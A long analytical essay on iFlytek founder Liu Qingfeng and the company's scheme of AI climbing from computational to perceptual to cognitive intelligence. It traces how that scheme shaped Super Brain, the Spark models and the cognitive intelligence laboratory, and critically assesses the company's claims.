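# Liu Qingfeng's account of AI moving from perceptual to cognitive intelligence

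## The three levels and how Liu Qingfeng has used them

Liu Qingfeng is the founder and chairman of iFlytek, a Chinese company that sells speech recognition, speech synthesis and, since 2023, large language models. These models are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write and reason. iFlytek came out of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in 1999. Its first aim was to make machines talk, according to a profile of Hu Yu, then its executive president, that Huawei published in about 2018. USTC kept a stake, and in April 2015 the university's asset-management company, Liu and thirteen other individuals together controlled iFlytek with 21.3% of the shares.

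iFlytek describes the progress of AI as a climb through three levels: machines first calculate, then hear and see, then understand and reason. Liu is the company's public face, and parts of this vocabulary turn up in his speeches. The full scheme, though, comes from the company's filings and launch events and from Hu Yu. In the dated speeches and interviews discussed below Liu never recites all three levels, though he may well have done so on other occasions.

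### What the levels mean

The fullest early statement of the three levels is in the glossary at the front of iFlytek's April 2015 plan to sell new shares (科大讯飞, 2015). The company divides AI by level of development into computational intelligence (*jisuan zhineng*), perceptual intelligence (*ganzhi zhineng*) and cognitive intelligence (*renzhi zhineng*), and calls these the main stages.

This glossary defines perceptual intelligence as imitating human senses such as hearing and sight through mathematical modelling and learning from large amounts of data. A computer at this stage can recognise speech, classify images or drive a car. Cognitive intelligence, the high-level stage, means imitating abilities that only the human brain has, which iFlytek lists as understanding language, representing knowledge, reasoning by association, and learning and improving on one's own. The glossary's examples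 of typical systems are programs that answer questions, mark essays, serve customers or diagnose patients.

iFlytek left computational intelligence without a definition. An example came in December of the same year, at a product launch that a stockbroker's analyst, Cheng (程, 2015), in *AI 复始，万物更新*, wrote up for clients. The company's example of the lowest level was the computer that beats people at chess. Perception covered speech and image recognition, which iFlytek considered ready for practical use, and cognition was the hardest level, where researchers were still feeling their way. The bottom level therefore amounts to fast calculation, storage and search. (Elsewhere in computer science "computational intelligence" usually means something quite different, a family of methods that includes neural networks, fuzzy logic and evolutionary algorithms.)

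iFlytek's written definition of perception refers to a method and to tasks that computers could already do or nearly do. Its definition of cognition covers whatever only the brain can do. Taken strictly, no machine can ever meet that second definition, because an ability stops being exclusive to the brain once a machine acquires it. The examples are also debatable. iFlytek lists driving under perception, even though driving takes planning and some guesswork about other drivers. It lists essay marking under cognition, but software can mark essays to some extent by counting surface features such as sentence length and vocabulary.

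The levels are accompanied by a slogan, two short rhythmic phrases in Chinese, about moving from machines that can "hear and speak" to machines that can "understand and think". In the share plan, iFlytek presents Super Brain, the research programme on cognitive intelligence that it started in 2014, as the way to get from the first to the second. The slogan is at least three months older than the glossary, since the news site Huanqiu (环球网, 2015) carried it in a report on an iFlytek event for software developers in Beijing on 24 January 2015. It leaves out computation and divides the field in two. This was convenient for a speech company, because hearing and speaking described what it already sold, while understanding and thinking described what it was asking investors to pay for.

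Marking an oral exam involves all three levels. By April 2015 iFlytek's software was scoring English listening and speaking tests in school entrance exams in more than ten provinces and cities. Suppose a pupil hears a story in which a boy misses the bus and walks home, and then has to say how the boy got home. The pupil answers, "He took the bus." Turning the sound into text is perception, and so is checking the pronunciation, which iFlytek lists among its perceptual technologies. The answer is fluent and well pronounced but wrong. Recognizing the error takes cognition, because the software has to connect the question, the story and the reply. Adding up the marks is computation.

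Wei Si, a scientist at iFlytek, made much the same distinction at the January event. He told the developers that automatic scoring, error detection and speaking assessment basically met users' needs. But he said an automatic teacher resembling a human one was still far off, and natural language understanding needed a breakthrough.

### Whose scheme it is

Nothing shows that Liu invented the three stages. He chaired the board meeting on 25 April 2015 that approved the share plan by eleven votes to none, so he at least formally endorsed the glossary. But iFlytek did not claim to have devised the stages. It introduced them with "AI can be divided into", as one would introduce a textbook classification. Cheng, too, credits the December version to the company and names no speaker.

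The April 2015 plan is the earliest dated statement of all three levels found so far. Hu Yu, who led Super Brain, told Huawei that the project's launch in 2014 was connected with an announcement of iFlytek's definition of AI, which would make the scheme a little older. But he was recalling this about four years later, and the English quotation is garbled ("We announced our definition of AI as computational intelligence"), so it is weak evidence. The word "cognitive" was in wide use by 2015. In November of that year, Shen Xiaowei, IBM's chief technology officer for Greater China, told a robotics forum in Beijing chaired by Hu that the whole IT industry had entered a cognitive era. The origin of the three-part division remains unclear.

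Other Chinese researchers used similar schemes without mentioning Liu. In spring 2016 Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, gave an interview to a science magazine, which Zhu Yehua wrote up as *“弱人工智能+”时代来了* (Zhu, 2016), roughly "The age of 'weak AI plus' has arrived". Deng said AI generally divides into perceptual, cognitive and creative intelligence. His scheme leaves out the computational level and adds the creative level at the top, for machines with something like sudden insight or inspiration. He added that research on creative intelligence had not even begun.

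Tang Jie, also at Tsinghua, came closest to iFlytek's sequence. His essay on the next decade of AI, *浅谈人工智能的下一个十年* (唐, 2020), includes a diagram with three boxes labelled computing, perception and cognition. The first covers storage and computing, the second covers recognising text, images, objects and voices, and the third covers reasoning and organising and generating knowledge. Tang cites as authorities the Canadian deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Bo, a senior Tsinghua AI researcher. He sees Zhang's programme for a "third generation" of AI as the move from a perceptual to a cognitive era.

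Tang borrows psychologists' distinction between two systems of thought from a 2019 lecture by Bengio. System 1 is fast, intuitive and unconscious; System 2 is deliberate and logical, and people can put its steps into words. On this view, deep learning mostly handled System 1 tasks, and cognition meant adding System 2. Tang's group had built a program on that plan. One neural network read text and proposed relevant facts, and a second combined them to answer questions that need several facts in a chain. Tang reported good results on such questions but conceded that the program was still weak at reasoning. His "cognitive intelligence" is more specific than iFlytek's because it rests on a theory of how people think rather than a list of things people can do.

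In the version he gave Huawei, Hu Yu added "motion intelligence" next to perceptual intelligence and gave humanoid and animal-like robots as the example. He identified cognitive intelligence with language, which in his view put humans at the top of the food chain.

| Version | Levels | Where board games go | Where language goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek, April 2015 | computational, perceptual, cognitive | no placing | cognitive |
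| iFlytek's launch event, December 2015, in Cheng | computing, perceptual, cognitive | computing (chess) | no placing |
| Deng, 2016, in Zhu | perceptual, cognitive, creative | perceptual (Go) | perceptual |
| Hu, about 2018, in Huawei | computational, perceptual with motion, cognitive | computational (Go) | cognitive |
| Tang, 2020 | computing, perception, cognition | perception (Go) | recognising text is perception; knowledge and reasoning are cognition |

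The disagreements in the last two columns are large. Hu put AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016, on the bottom level, while Tang put it one level higher. Hu seems to have asked what the machine does better than people, and answered calculation. Deng and Tang looked at how it works, and saw the same deep learning that recognises faces and voices. The views on language are harder to reconcile. Hu treated its mastery as the peak of human intelligence and the biggest challenge left for AI, whereas Deng, two years earlier, had counted natural language understanding among the perceptual tasks on which machines already rivalled people. None of the versions includes a test that would decide between them.

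### Liu's statements, 2016 to 2026

On the evening of 24 March 2016, nine days after the last game between AlphaGo and Lee, Liu took part in a televised debate at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on the island of Hainan. The Forum's briefing, *机器人与人工智能* ("Robots and artificial intelligence", 2016), summarises what the speakers said rather than transcribing it. The organisers use the phrase "from computation to perception to cognition" as background in the opening paragraph and don't attribute it to anyone on the panel.

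Liu explained AlphaGo as a combination of a deep neural network and a decision-making model, and said it could look up to 40 moves ahead. Networks of this kind had proved effective in 2011 and had since brought large gains in speech and image recognition. He pointed out that AlphaGo had studied only 160,000 games, though these contained 30 million positions. He said machines would keep getting stronger at Go but were still far from understanding what people mean and the context in which they say it. This is the distinction between perception and cognition, though he didn't use those terms.

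Later in the debate, Liu said that iFlytek's route was deep learning, which he related to the brain's nerves, but that one need not fully understand human neurons to build AI. He compared this to flight, which people had achieved with aeroplanes that stay up by different aerodynamics from birds. The comparison matters for the scheme because iFlytek had defined cognitive intelligence as the imitation of abilities found only in the human brain, and Liu evidently thought a machine could match those abilities without working the way the brain does.

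He also said that machines could already mark exam papers in place of teachers and would free a good part of their time. This is a little inconsistent with the rest of what he said, because a year earlier his company had listed automatic essay marking as typical of the cognitive stage, which depends on understanding meaning. Either machines had reached part of that stage by 2016, or they could mark papers without much understanding. Liu did not say which, at least in the organisers' summary.

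By September 2018 Liu was already talking about general AI, meaning AI that is not confined to one trade or task. He spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai under the title "AI will be a great historical process". A digest of the speeches, CDA数据分析师's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享* (2018), gives his talk only a few lines. He forecast that within a year speech-to-speech translation would reach grade eight, the top level of the Chinese test for English majors. He said the next stage of AI would depend on three things. The first was a breakthrough in algorithms, so that machines could learn on their own without masses of training data and the AI of particular industries could become general. The second was finding out whether brain science and mathematical modelling could be joined, which suggests a more favourable view of neuroscience than his remarks about birds. The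 third was what he called human–machine coupling, in which people and machines work together to get more done.

Learning on one's own is one of the four abilities in iFlytek's 2015 definition of cognition. So in 2018 Liu was asking for an ability that iFlytek already counted as cognitive, and giving general AI as the reason. His move from "cognitive" to "general" was gradual and started well before ChatGPT.

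On 6 May 2023 iFlytek brought the older word into a product name when it released Spark, which it calls a "cognitive large model". Twelve days later Liu spoke at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin. Ma (2023) reports in *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC* that he presented cognitive large models as a breakthrough for generative AI, but also said that a pure large model has trouble keeping its knowledge up to date and can get facts wrong. This is a notable concession about models named after the highest level, since representing knowledge is another of the four abilities. Liu added that China needed to learn from the most advanced technology abroad and develop independent and controllable platforms of its own.

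iFlytek told the story of how it got there in a letter to investors at the front of iFlytek's *2023 年年度报告*, its annual report for 2023. The letter is unsigned and so counts as the company's, although its last paragraph repeats the title of Liu's 2018 speech almost word for word. It presents Spark as the fruit of 24 years of persistence on the way from hearing and speaking to understanding and thinking. The stations on that way are early work on the meaning of language in 2011, Super Brain in 2014, and the national laboratory for cognitive intelligence, which the letter dates to 2017.

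Earlier accounts suggest that iFlytek saw a straight path from 1999 to cognitive intelligence only in hindsight. In its 2015 share plan, the company said it had extended its core research from the perceptual to the cognitive stage in 2014. Hu told Huawei that the founders did not know in 1999 that they were working on AI, and that his team realized only around 2004 that they held a key piece of it. The company did start early on language, though, as Cheng records that telecoms and finance firms were using its language-understanding software from 2010.

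The definitions had also changed. The glossary of iFlytek's 2023 report describes AI as systems that perceive, cognise, decide and act as people do. It defines only perceptual and cognitive intelligence, and omits computational intelligence. Perceptual intelligence now includes seeing and recognising as well as hearing and speaking. Cognitive intelligence is still the ability to understand and think, but its definition no longer includes the abilities that only the brain has. It lists services instead: educational assessment, help with diagnosis, support for court hearings, customer service and machine translation.

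Elsewhere in the same report, the company also calls ChatGPT a cognitive large model and describes such models as a first step towards general AI. It lists seven core capabilities of general AI, including writing long texts, mathematics and code, and compares Spark with OpenAI's models. The company was now measuring progress by scores against a named competitor. Its metaphor had also changed, and the letter describes general AI as a long-distance run in which only a platform under China's own control can secure the initiative.

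Liu has kept to that theme. iFLYTEK's *Embracing the Future of Autonomous and Controllable Large Models* (2024) records a keynote in Tianjin in June 2024 on Spark's progress and industrial uses. The image of a long-distance run appears again in the title of a November 2026 video interview, Xinhuanet's *刘庆峰：人工智能是一场需要凝心聚力的长跑* (2026). Its topics include self-reliance "across the full stack", from chips to applications.

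Part of the old scheme survives in an interview from March 2026, when Liu was attending the annual session of China's legislature as a deputy. Zheng and Yang (2026) asked him about devices and robots in *AI将成为全民智能助手*, "AI will become everyone's intelligent assistant". He answered that AI hardware would be everywhere, in glasses, watches, desk lamps and household robots. Each device would perceive its surroundings through several senses, while a model behind it analysed, reasoned and decided. He said a robot must first be able to see and hear, then understand the scene and plan its own route, and must also read people's gestures, faces and voices.

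In the interview, perception still comes before understanding, but the levels are now parts of one machine that work within the same second, whereas in 2015 they were periods in the history of a technology. The terms "cognitive intelligence" and "general AI" do not appear in the interview.

By October 2026 Liu was mostly promoting iFlytek as an alternative to American suppliers. In China Daily's *Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion* (2026), he made that case without mentioning stages of AI. He conceded that the United States still led in computing infrastructure and in pushing models to their limits, but argued that foreign developers and governments came to iFlytek because it could train models on Chinese computing platforms as well as on those of the American chipmaker Nvidia, and because they could see its systems in use in Chinese schools, clinics and energy companies. He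 also said iFlytek was betting on combining voice technology with large language models, for use in homes and robots where several people may be talking at a distance.

### Risk, jobs and regulation

Liu does not derive a view about risk, employment or regulation from the three levels in any of these speeches and interviews, though he does hold views on the last two. In March 2026 he told Zheng and Yang that large models were rapidly reshaping the structure of industry and employment. In response, he proposed AI lessons for all schoolchildren, vocational courses in working alongside machines, degrees that combine AI with another subject, and subsidised computing and software for one-person companies. For AI family doctors and health assistants, he wanted entry standards covering data security and accuracy, continuous monitoring in use, and clear rules on who is responsible. Each proposal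 is based on what the tools do in a workplace or a clinic and does not depend on the three levels.

Deng, by contrast, did use the levels to argue about risk. In 2016 he told Zhu that people had no need to fear an AI that surpasses them, because cognitive intelligence had seen no fundamental breakthrough and AlphaGo's victories rested on perceptual intelligence and big data. Liu was also reassuring about AlphaGo that spring, but his reason was that people had made the machine, so its victory was humanity surpassing itself. Unlike Deng's argument, Liu's does not depend on the lack of a breakthrough in cognitive intelligence.

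## How the scheme shaped iFlytek's research

### Super Brain and its budget

iFlytek turned the climb from perception to cognition into a research plan in 2014, when it started Super Brain. In the summary of its 2014 annual report, the company's slogan ended in "understand and predict" instead of "understand and think", so the wording had not quite settled.

The programme's four targets were the abilities that iFlytek's glossary lists under cognition: language understanding, knowledge representation (storing facts in a form that a program can use), reasoning, and self-directed learning. Suppose a pupil asks whether the writer Lu Xun could have read a novel published in 1940. The program has to understand the question, have a record that Lu Xun died in 1936, and conclude that he could not. If it gets this wrong, it should improve without an engineer rewriting it.

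iFlytek relied on its speech cloud for the learning. The cloud was an online service that the company had run since 2010. Outside developers built it into their apps, and it turned users' speech into text. By April 2015 it was handling about 100 million requests a day and supported more than 60,000 outside apps. iFlytek planned to use the data from this traffic to improve its models. Better models would attract more developers and users, who would supply more data. Hu Yu, speaking to Huawei, compared this effect to ripples spreading in water. The company called such data decisive for Super Brain in the feasibility study for the share plan.

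A loop like this probably suits speech better than reasoning. When users correct a misheard word in a text message, they give the system the right answer, but they may not notice a wrong conclusion, and then the data contain no correction to learn from.

In its share plan, iFlytek budgeted 352 million yuan for Super Brain and 1.8 billion for classroom and online teaching products, so the research got about a sixth of the total. The 352 million was roughly a fifth of the company's 2014 revenue and nearly as much as that year's net profit of 379 million, but it also had to cover equipment and 15,000 square metres of new offices and laboratories. iFlytek forecast average yearly sales of 983 million yuan from the teaching products once they were fully running. It gave no sales forecast for Super Brain, though it expected the teaching products to use Super Brain's algorithms to check homework.

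The plan put cognition first. iFlytek would begin with core methods for understanding language, then apply them to assessing spoken language, marking written exams in all subjects, answering school questions, extracting the content of conversations, and translating speech. Perception came second, but iFlytek continued to fund work on more expressive synthetic voices, dialect recognition, and microphones that pick up a speaker across a room. Three of the five cognitive applications were for schools and exams, where iFlytek already had customers.

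### A machine for the college entrance exam

iFlytek also led a project under the 863 Program, a state programme for high-technology research, to build a machine that could eventually pass China's college entrance exam. More than 30 universities and institutes took part, among them Tsinghua, Peking University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the feasibility study, iFlytek said that the project brought together over 60% of the country's AI experts, without explaining whom it counted as an expert.

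An exam was a sensible target for cognition because it tests language, knowledge and reasoning together, and people already know what the marks mean. It is unclear how the project ended. iFlytek did not mention the entrance exam when it listed its main results in cognition in December 2017. Its 2023 annual report did not include the exam among the company's earlier language breakthroughs either, though it included the licensing exam for doctors and a qualifying exam for translators. iFlytek would surely have listed a pass both times, so the machine probably never achieved one.

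iFlytek had more success with marking the exam than with sitting it. Hu told Huawei about a trial in Jiangsu province in which two different AI systems scored college entrance papers. On the Chinese essays their marks differed by less than seven points on average. He put their consistency at 92.82%, more than five points above the average for two human teachers.

This figure measures how well the two systems agreed with each other, not whether either agreed with good teachers. Two programs that both relied on surface features would agree very well and could still be wrong about the same essays. Hu gave no figure comparing each system's marks with those of a panel of experienced examiners, which would have been more useful. Education authorities still bought the technology, and the company says it had been used in the entrance exams of 14 provinces and cities by the end of 2023.

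### The contest results

In December 2017 iFlytek announced to the stock exchange that the science ministry had approved its laboratory for cognitive intelligence. As proof of progress in cognition since 2014, the company listed first places in contests on common sense, extracting facts from text, reading comprehension, image analysis and translation.

Two of these contests are odd choices. One involved finding nodules in lung scans, and the other used Cityscapes, a collection of street images for self-driving cars. In 2015 the company had classed image classification and driving as perception, but it now listed both contests under "image recognition and understanding" and counted them as cognitive. This can be defended for the lung scans, since medical diagnosis was on the 2015 list of cognitive systems, but finding a nodule is only a small part of a diagnosis. The boundary is so loose that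 almost any good result could count as progress in cognition.

The claim about common sense is the easiest to check, because the organisers of the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge published every score. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz explain the idea in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* with a pair of sentences. In one, John takes the water bottle out of the backpack so that "it" will be lighter, and "it" is the backpack. In the other, he takes the bottle out so that "it" will be handy, and "it" is the bottle. The two sentences have the same grammatical structure, so a reader has to know that a backpack weighs less once something comes out of it, and that a bottle is easier to reach outside a bag than inside.

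No program faced a pair like that, because the organisers kept such sentences for a second round. The first round used looser pronoun puzzles, such as one about a donkey that wishes a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did". A program needed at least 90% in the first round to advance, and at least 90% in the second to win the $25,000 prize. The organisers' website, Commonsense Reasoning, also offered prizes of $500 to $1,000 to the top three programs that scored above 65%. No program reached 65%.

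Quan Liu, whom the organisers list under USTC and not iFlytek, had the top score in the Winograd Schema Challenge, with 35 of the 60 questions correct (58.33%). Charlie Ortiz, one of the organisers, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* that random answers would have scored 44% and that people scored a little over 90%.

The 58% is a corrected score. Unexpected punctuation in the input files had affected a handful of questions, so the organisers reported a second set of scores on repaired files. On the original files Liu's best score was 48.33%, level with a program from the Open University of Cyprus. That is 29 right answers, and by a rough calculation someone who guessed every answer would do at least as well about three times in ten. A guesser would reach the corrected score only about one time in fifty, though Liu entered three versions and so had three tries. iFlytek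 told investors only that it had come first, which is true of the corrected scores but is very weak evidence of common sense.

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests reading by asking a program questions about short passages. If a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, and the question is when the bridge opened, the program has to pick out "1932". In the original version, every answer is a stretch of the passage, so a program can answer many questions by matching their words to words near the answer. The later SQuAD 2.0 also has questions that the passage doesn't answer, and the program must recognise these.

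iFlytek claimed first place on SQuAD in 2017. Cai (2019), in *iFLYTEK CEO*, an interview with Liu Qingfeng for the state broadcaster CGTN, reports an award on SQuAD 2.0 in early April 2019. In its 2023 annual report the company added that its system had been the first in the world to exceed human reading comprehension on SQuAD. It gave no score with either of its own claims, so the margins remain unknown. In any case, beating people at SQuAD means beating them at finding answers in short passages, which is a good deal less than understanding what one reads.

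In the same interview, Liu told Cai that AI could not yet match a six-year-old in what the English text calls "binary reasoning", and that it could hardly amend its own programming without human help. Reasoning and self-directed learning were two of Super Brain's four targets, and five years into the programme Liu evidently thought AI was still weak at both.

### The doctors' exam

The best evidence for Super Brain comes from medicine. *Master clinical medical knowledge at certificated-doctor-level with deep learning model* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes Med3R, a system that researchers at Tsinghua and iFlytek built together. Med3R took the written part of China's 2017 medical licensing exam and scored 456, higher than 96.3% of the human candidates. The test has 600 multiple-choice questions, so at one point each, the system got about three quarters right.

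*Medical Exam Question Answering with Large-scale Reading Comprehension* (2018) describes the general approach to this exam. A doctor sitting the exam relies on memory and experience, but the program can search a large collection of medical texts for passages relevant to the question, which may include a short description of a patient. It then compares the possible answers with these passages and chooses the best. The task is harder than SQuAD because the program isn't given the right passage and may have to combine several facts to reach the answer.

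Wu and colleagues call Med3R's way of learning and reasoning "human-like", and report that it also gave more accurate and consistent diagnoses than human experts on real patient records. It was a real achievement for 2017. *Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China's National Medical Licensing Examination* reports that general-purpose models from the Chinese company DeepSeek have since averaged about 91% on past questions from the exam. But choosing among printed answers is easier than examining a patient, because patients may leave out an important symptom.

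Unlike the entrance-exam machine, the medical work led to a product. iFlytek sells an assistant that suggests diagnoses to doctors in local clinics and checks their prescriptions. The company said that by January 2024 the assistant was in regular use in more than 400 counties and districts and had made over 740 million suggestions. These figures indicate wide use but don't measure how often the suggestions helped.

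### Super Brain 2030

In February 2022 Liu announced a successor, Super Brain 2030, which aimed to put a robot in every home. iFlytek's later definition of the plan goes well beyond language to include perception better than a person's, specialist knowledge, emotion, flexible movement and continuous self-improvement. The company had been working on cognitive intelligence, the scheme's top level, for eight years, but the new plan returned to perception and added a physical body.

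The news site Huanqiu gives the dates and technical goals of the three phases in *科大讯飞宣布启动“讯飞超脑2030计划”* (2022), and iFLYTEK (2022) names the first products in an English press release. At the time, the company had a prototype exoskeleton for rehabilitation, but its four-legged robot was still being designed. The best sources on the plan's results are the annual report for 2023 and accounts of iFlytek's developer festival in October 2026. Zhao (赵, 2026) previews the festival's Beijing exhibition in *科大讯飞1024开发者节北京科博展启幕在即*, and The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026) covers the launches in *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6及系列产品，推动全国产AI迈向规模化应用*.

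| Phase | What iFlytek promised in 2022 | What it had shown by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | virtual teachers, doctors and service clerks; robot pets; depression screening for children and teenagers | virtual characters in public use; mental-health screening in schools |
| 2023–2025 | exoskeletons that let disabled and elderly people walk unaided; virtual characters that begin to read emotions | a speech model that recognises emotion in voices |
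| 2025–2030 | companion robots that learn by themselves and have common sense | hardware and software for robot makers; robots for shops and warehouses |

The software did better than the machines. In the 2023 report, iFlytek said that a virtual character had interviewed pupils in secondary schools in several provinces and screened them for mental-health problems with nearly 90% accuracy. Liu told China Daily that another answers travellers in more than 30 languages at Bangkok's Don Mueang airport.

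Zhao's preview mentions neither an exoskeleton nor a robot pet. The preview covers only one exhibition, so iFlytek may still have these products, but it had promised both by 2025 and would have had good reason to show them. Its deadline for the companion robot is 2030. For now, iFlytek offers a "robot super brain platform", a set of boards, microphones and software that lets a robot keep talking while it works. At the launch, a robot in a small shop fetched goods for a family of four and updated the order when they changed their minds.

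Two of the goals for 2030 date from the first Super Brain in 2014. Huanqiu lists common-sense reasoning and self-directed learning among the breakthroughs that the third phase still needs, although in 2017 iFlytek had presented a first place in common sense as a leading international result.

### Spark

iFlytek began work on Spark in December 2022, under a project name that already included "cognitive intelligence large model". The plan was to build one general model and then adapt it to education, medicine, cars, offices and other fields. In the 2023 report it describes Spark as able to understand language, draw on knowledge from many fields, work through a problem from start to finish, and keep evolving from data. These are close to the four targets of 2014, and the word "cognitive" presented the new model as the result of the old programme.

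In 2015 iFlytek had wanted to set up rules and procedures for turning human knowledge into data, and to build separate systems for marking, answering questions and translating. People would have entered the year of Lu Xun's death and the year of the novel, and the program would have compared them. Spark instead learns by predicting text, as other large language models do. Facts, grammar and ways of arguing end up in the same network, and nobody enters Lu Xun's dates by hand. The model can therefore handle questions that no engineer planned for, but a single wrong fact is harder to find and correct.

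The break was only partial. In 2015 iFlytek already expected deep neural networks to open a new route to knowledge and reasoning, and Med3R was also a deep-learning system. But iFlytek had not planned for one model trained on prediction to take over most of the separate tasks.

The current version, Spark X2.6, came out on 22 October 2026. Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026) reports that it has 293 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), of which about 30 billion are active for each piece of text. It can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once. iFlytek trained it entirely on Chinese chips, which have less memory and bandwidth than the company would like, and says new methods made training on very long texts about four times as efficient. A small version runs on laptops and other devices and passes harder tasks to the cloud.

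X2.6's performance remains uncertain. iFlytek says it matches leading systems on several benchmarks, while Liu said it does better in real workplaces than its public scores suggest. That may be true, but outsiders can't easily check it. In its 2023 report, the company cites first places for earlier versions in rankings by three Chinese publishers and institutes, but no comparable independent result for X2.6 has appeared.

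### How much the scheme decided

The three levels influenced iFlytek's research most in 2014 and 2015, when the company used them to order its work and to justify spending on language research that had no sales forecast. Even then, iFlytek was partly following others. In the feasibility study, it argued that the United States, Europe and Japan were already moving from speech to language understanding and machine learning, and that it needed to secure an early position. Its customers also wanted language software, as schools were asking for programs that could mark essays as well as pronunciation. iFlytek would probably have moved into language without the scheme, though perhaps more slowly and with less money.

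The scheme gave Spark its name, but developments elsewhere in the field led the work. iFlytek started the project within weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company based its list of core abilities on 48 tasks associated with ChatGPT and on the needs of its own developers. Its decision to train on Chinese chips owed more to American sanctions, which had targeted iFlytek twice, than to any theory of intelligence.

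By August 2026, the company had the same targets as the rest of the industry. Yicai's *科大讯飞将于今年全球1024开发者节推出全新主力通用大模型* (2026) reports that iFlytek's president, Wu Xiaoru, told investors the next model would reach the top tier in China in coding and in value for money per token. Neither goal had been among Super Brain's four targets.

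## The laboratory of cognitive intelligence and its link to USTC

### The approval in 2017

On 11 December 2017 China's Ministry of Science and Technology approved two new state key laboratories based in companies. One was for cognitive intelligence, with iFlytek as its host, and the other was for natural gas hydrates. State key laboratories belong to a national network that the ministry oversees, and most are in universities and research institutes.

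iFlytek announced the approval a week later in a stock-exchange filing, where it used the three-level scheme to justify the laboratory. The company said that this would be China's first national laboratory for the highest stage. In 2015 the scheme had been part of a glossary for investors. Now it was the rationale for a public institution, though the wording was still iFlytek's. The only motive that the company attributed to the ministry was a wish to improve the network of company-based laboratories, so it is unclear whether officials thought in terms of three levels at all.

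It is also unclear whether the status brought any money, as iFlytek's filing mentioned no state funding. The company expected the laboratory to strengthen its ability to innovate, to attract and train good researchers, and to help the businesses that had developed around its AI platform. It also told investors that it expected the laboratory to benefit sales and profits in the long run.

Reputation probably accounts for part of that effect. In its annual report for 2022, *2022 年年度报告* (2023), iFlytek calls itself part of China's "national team" in AI, lists the laboratory among its credentials, and says this standing has won the trust of customers, especially in education and medicine. Many of these customers are schools, clinics and local governments, and a ministry-approved laboratory presumably helps when iFlytek bids for their contracts. iFlytek booked 473 million yuan in one-off government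 grants that year, compared with a net profit of 561 million, but it does not say how much, if any, went to the laboratory.

In *China Unveils First National Key Laboratory for Cognitive Intelligence*, Tang Shihua (2017) named the first leaders of the laboratory, which took its name from the top level of the scheme, cognitive intelligence. Liu Qingfeng headed the administrative committee, and Hu Guoping, the head of iFlytek's research institute (not the Hu Yu who led Super Brain), became director, so iFlytek's own people held the two posts with executive power. Li Deyi, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, headed the academic board.

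### The research mandate

The laboratory's mandate in the filing is half theoretical and half practical. The theoretical half covers deep learning for cognition, the automatic building of knowledge, and reasoning. For example, if hundreds of medical articles mention the same two drugs, people could read them and record in a database that the drugs are dangerous together. The laboratory was to find ways for a program to extract that fact by itself and then conclude that a particular patient's prescription is unsafe.

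The practical half covers conversation between people and machines, automatic assessment, software to assist at trials, and what iFlytek called cognitive medicine. The company said from the start that industry's needs would guide the research, and named education, justice, medicine, cars, customer service and smart homes. By 2022 it was selling products in all six fields.

Contest results suggest that the theoretical work stayed close to the mandate. iFlytek's 2022 report lists 16 contests the company won that year, seven of which tested knowledge or reasoning. In October, for example, a group of its models answered 93.48% of questions correctly on QASC, a test of common-sense reasoning, which the company says was above the human average. That is far above the 58% of the 2016 Winograd challenge, although the tests are different.

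iFlytek credits the laboratory by name with only one of the 16 wins. This was a contest in August on answering questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. To work out which river flows through the capital of Hungary, a program has to follow one link from Hungary to Budapest and another from Budapest to the Danube. The task combines stored knowledge with reasoning, so it fits the mandate well.

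iFlytek also gives the laboratory some credit for Spark, saying in its results for the first quarter of 2023, published in 中国证券报 (2023), the China Securities Journal, that the programme drew on the laboratory's long accumulation of research. The annual report gives more detail about what the company had to build on. iFlytek had long used the Transformer, the network design behind large language models, for speech recognition and translation. It had data from its products and experience of training on Chinese hardware from a state project it had led. It had also released more than 40 Chinese language models for anyone to use. But iFlytek presents all this as the company's achievement, and it is impossible to tell which parts came from the laboratory.

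The practical half of the mandate has the same problem. iFlytek built software for courts, and by the end of 2022 the AI platform it had planned for the Supreme People's Court covered more than 1,800 of them. This is what the filing promised, but it might well have happened without a state laboratory, since courts were already a market for the company.

### USTC's part

iFlytek was the only host that the company named in 2017. Its ties with USTC were much older, and iFLYTEK's company history dates its first research laboratories with the university and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences to 2000. But USTC did not appear in the announcement.

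According to *BDAA\认知智能全国重点实验室*, an unofficial online guide to the USTC side of the laboratory, USTC and iFlytek built the laboratory jointly, and it is among the first 20 National Key Laboratories. These succeeded the old state key laboratories. In Chinese, the name changed by one word, from *guojia* ("state") to *quanguo* ("nationwide").

The change probably took place between late August 2022 and April 2023. iFlytek's 2022 report, published in April 2023, lists the laboratory among the first "benchmark" National Key Laboratories, but the entry for the knowledge-graph contest on 26 August still uses the old name. These dates are uncertain because old names can stay in use after a change. In May 2023 the laboratory was still asking researchers to write "State Key Laboratory" in their English papers. The terms between the two hosts, such as who pays for what and who appoints the director,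 are also unclear.

iFlytek continued to describe the laboratory as its own. In iFlytek's *2024 年年度报告* (2025), its annual report for 2024, the company lists it as a national platform that iFlytek built, and does not mention USTC. The company lists a national engineering centre for speech and language in the same way, although 语音及语言信息处理国家工程研究中心, as the centre is called in Chinese, has its website at USTC. The centre held its eleventh open day at iFlytek. The two institutions roughly follow the old slogan, with one for hearing and speaking and the other for understanding and thinking.

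USTC also still owned part of iFlytek through its asset-management company, which held 3.59% of the shares at the end of 2022, while Liu held 7.24%, according to the summary of iFlytek's annual report, *2022 年年度报告摘要* (2023). China Mobile held 10.66%, but Liu and the USTC company had agreed to vote together, and iFlytek named them as its controllers. The university therefore gains when its partner iFlytek sells products.

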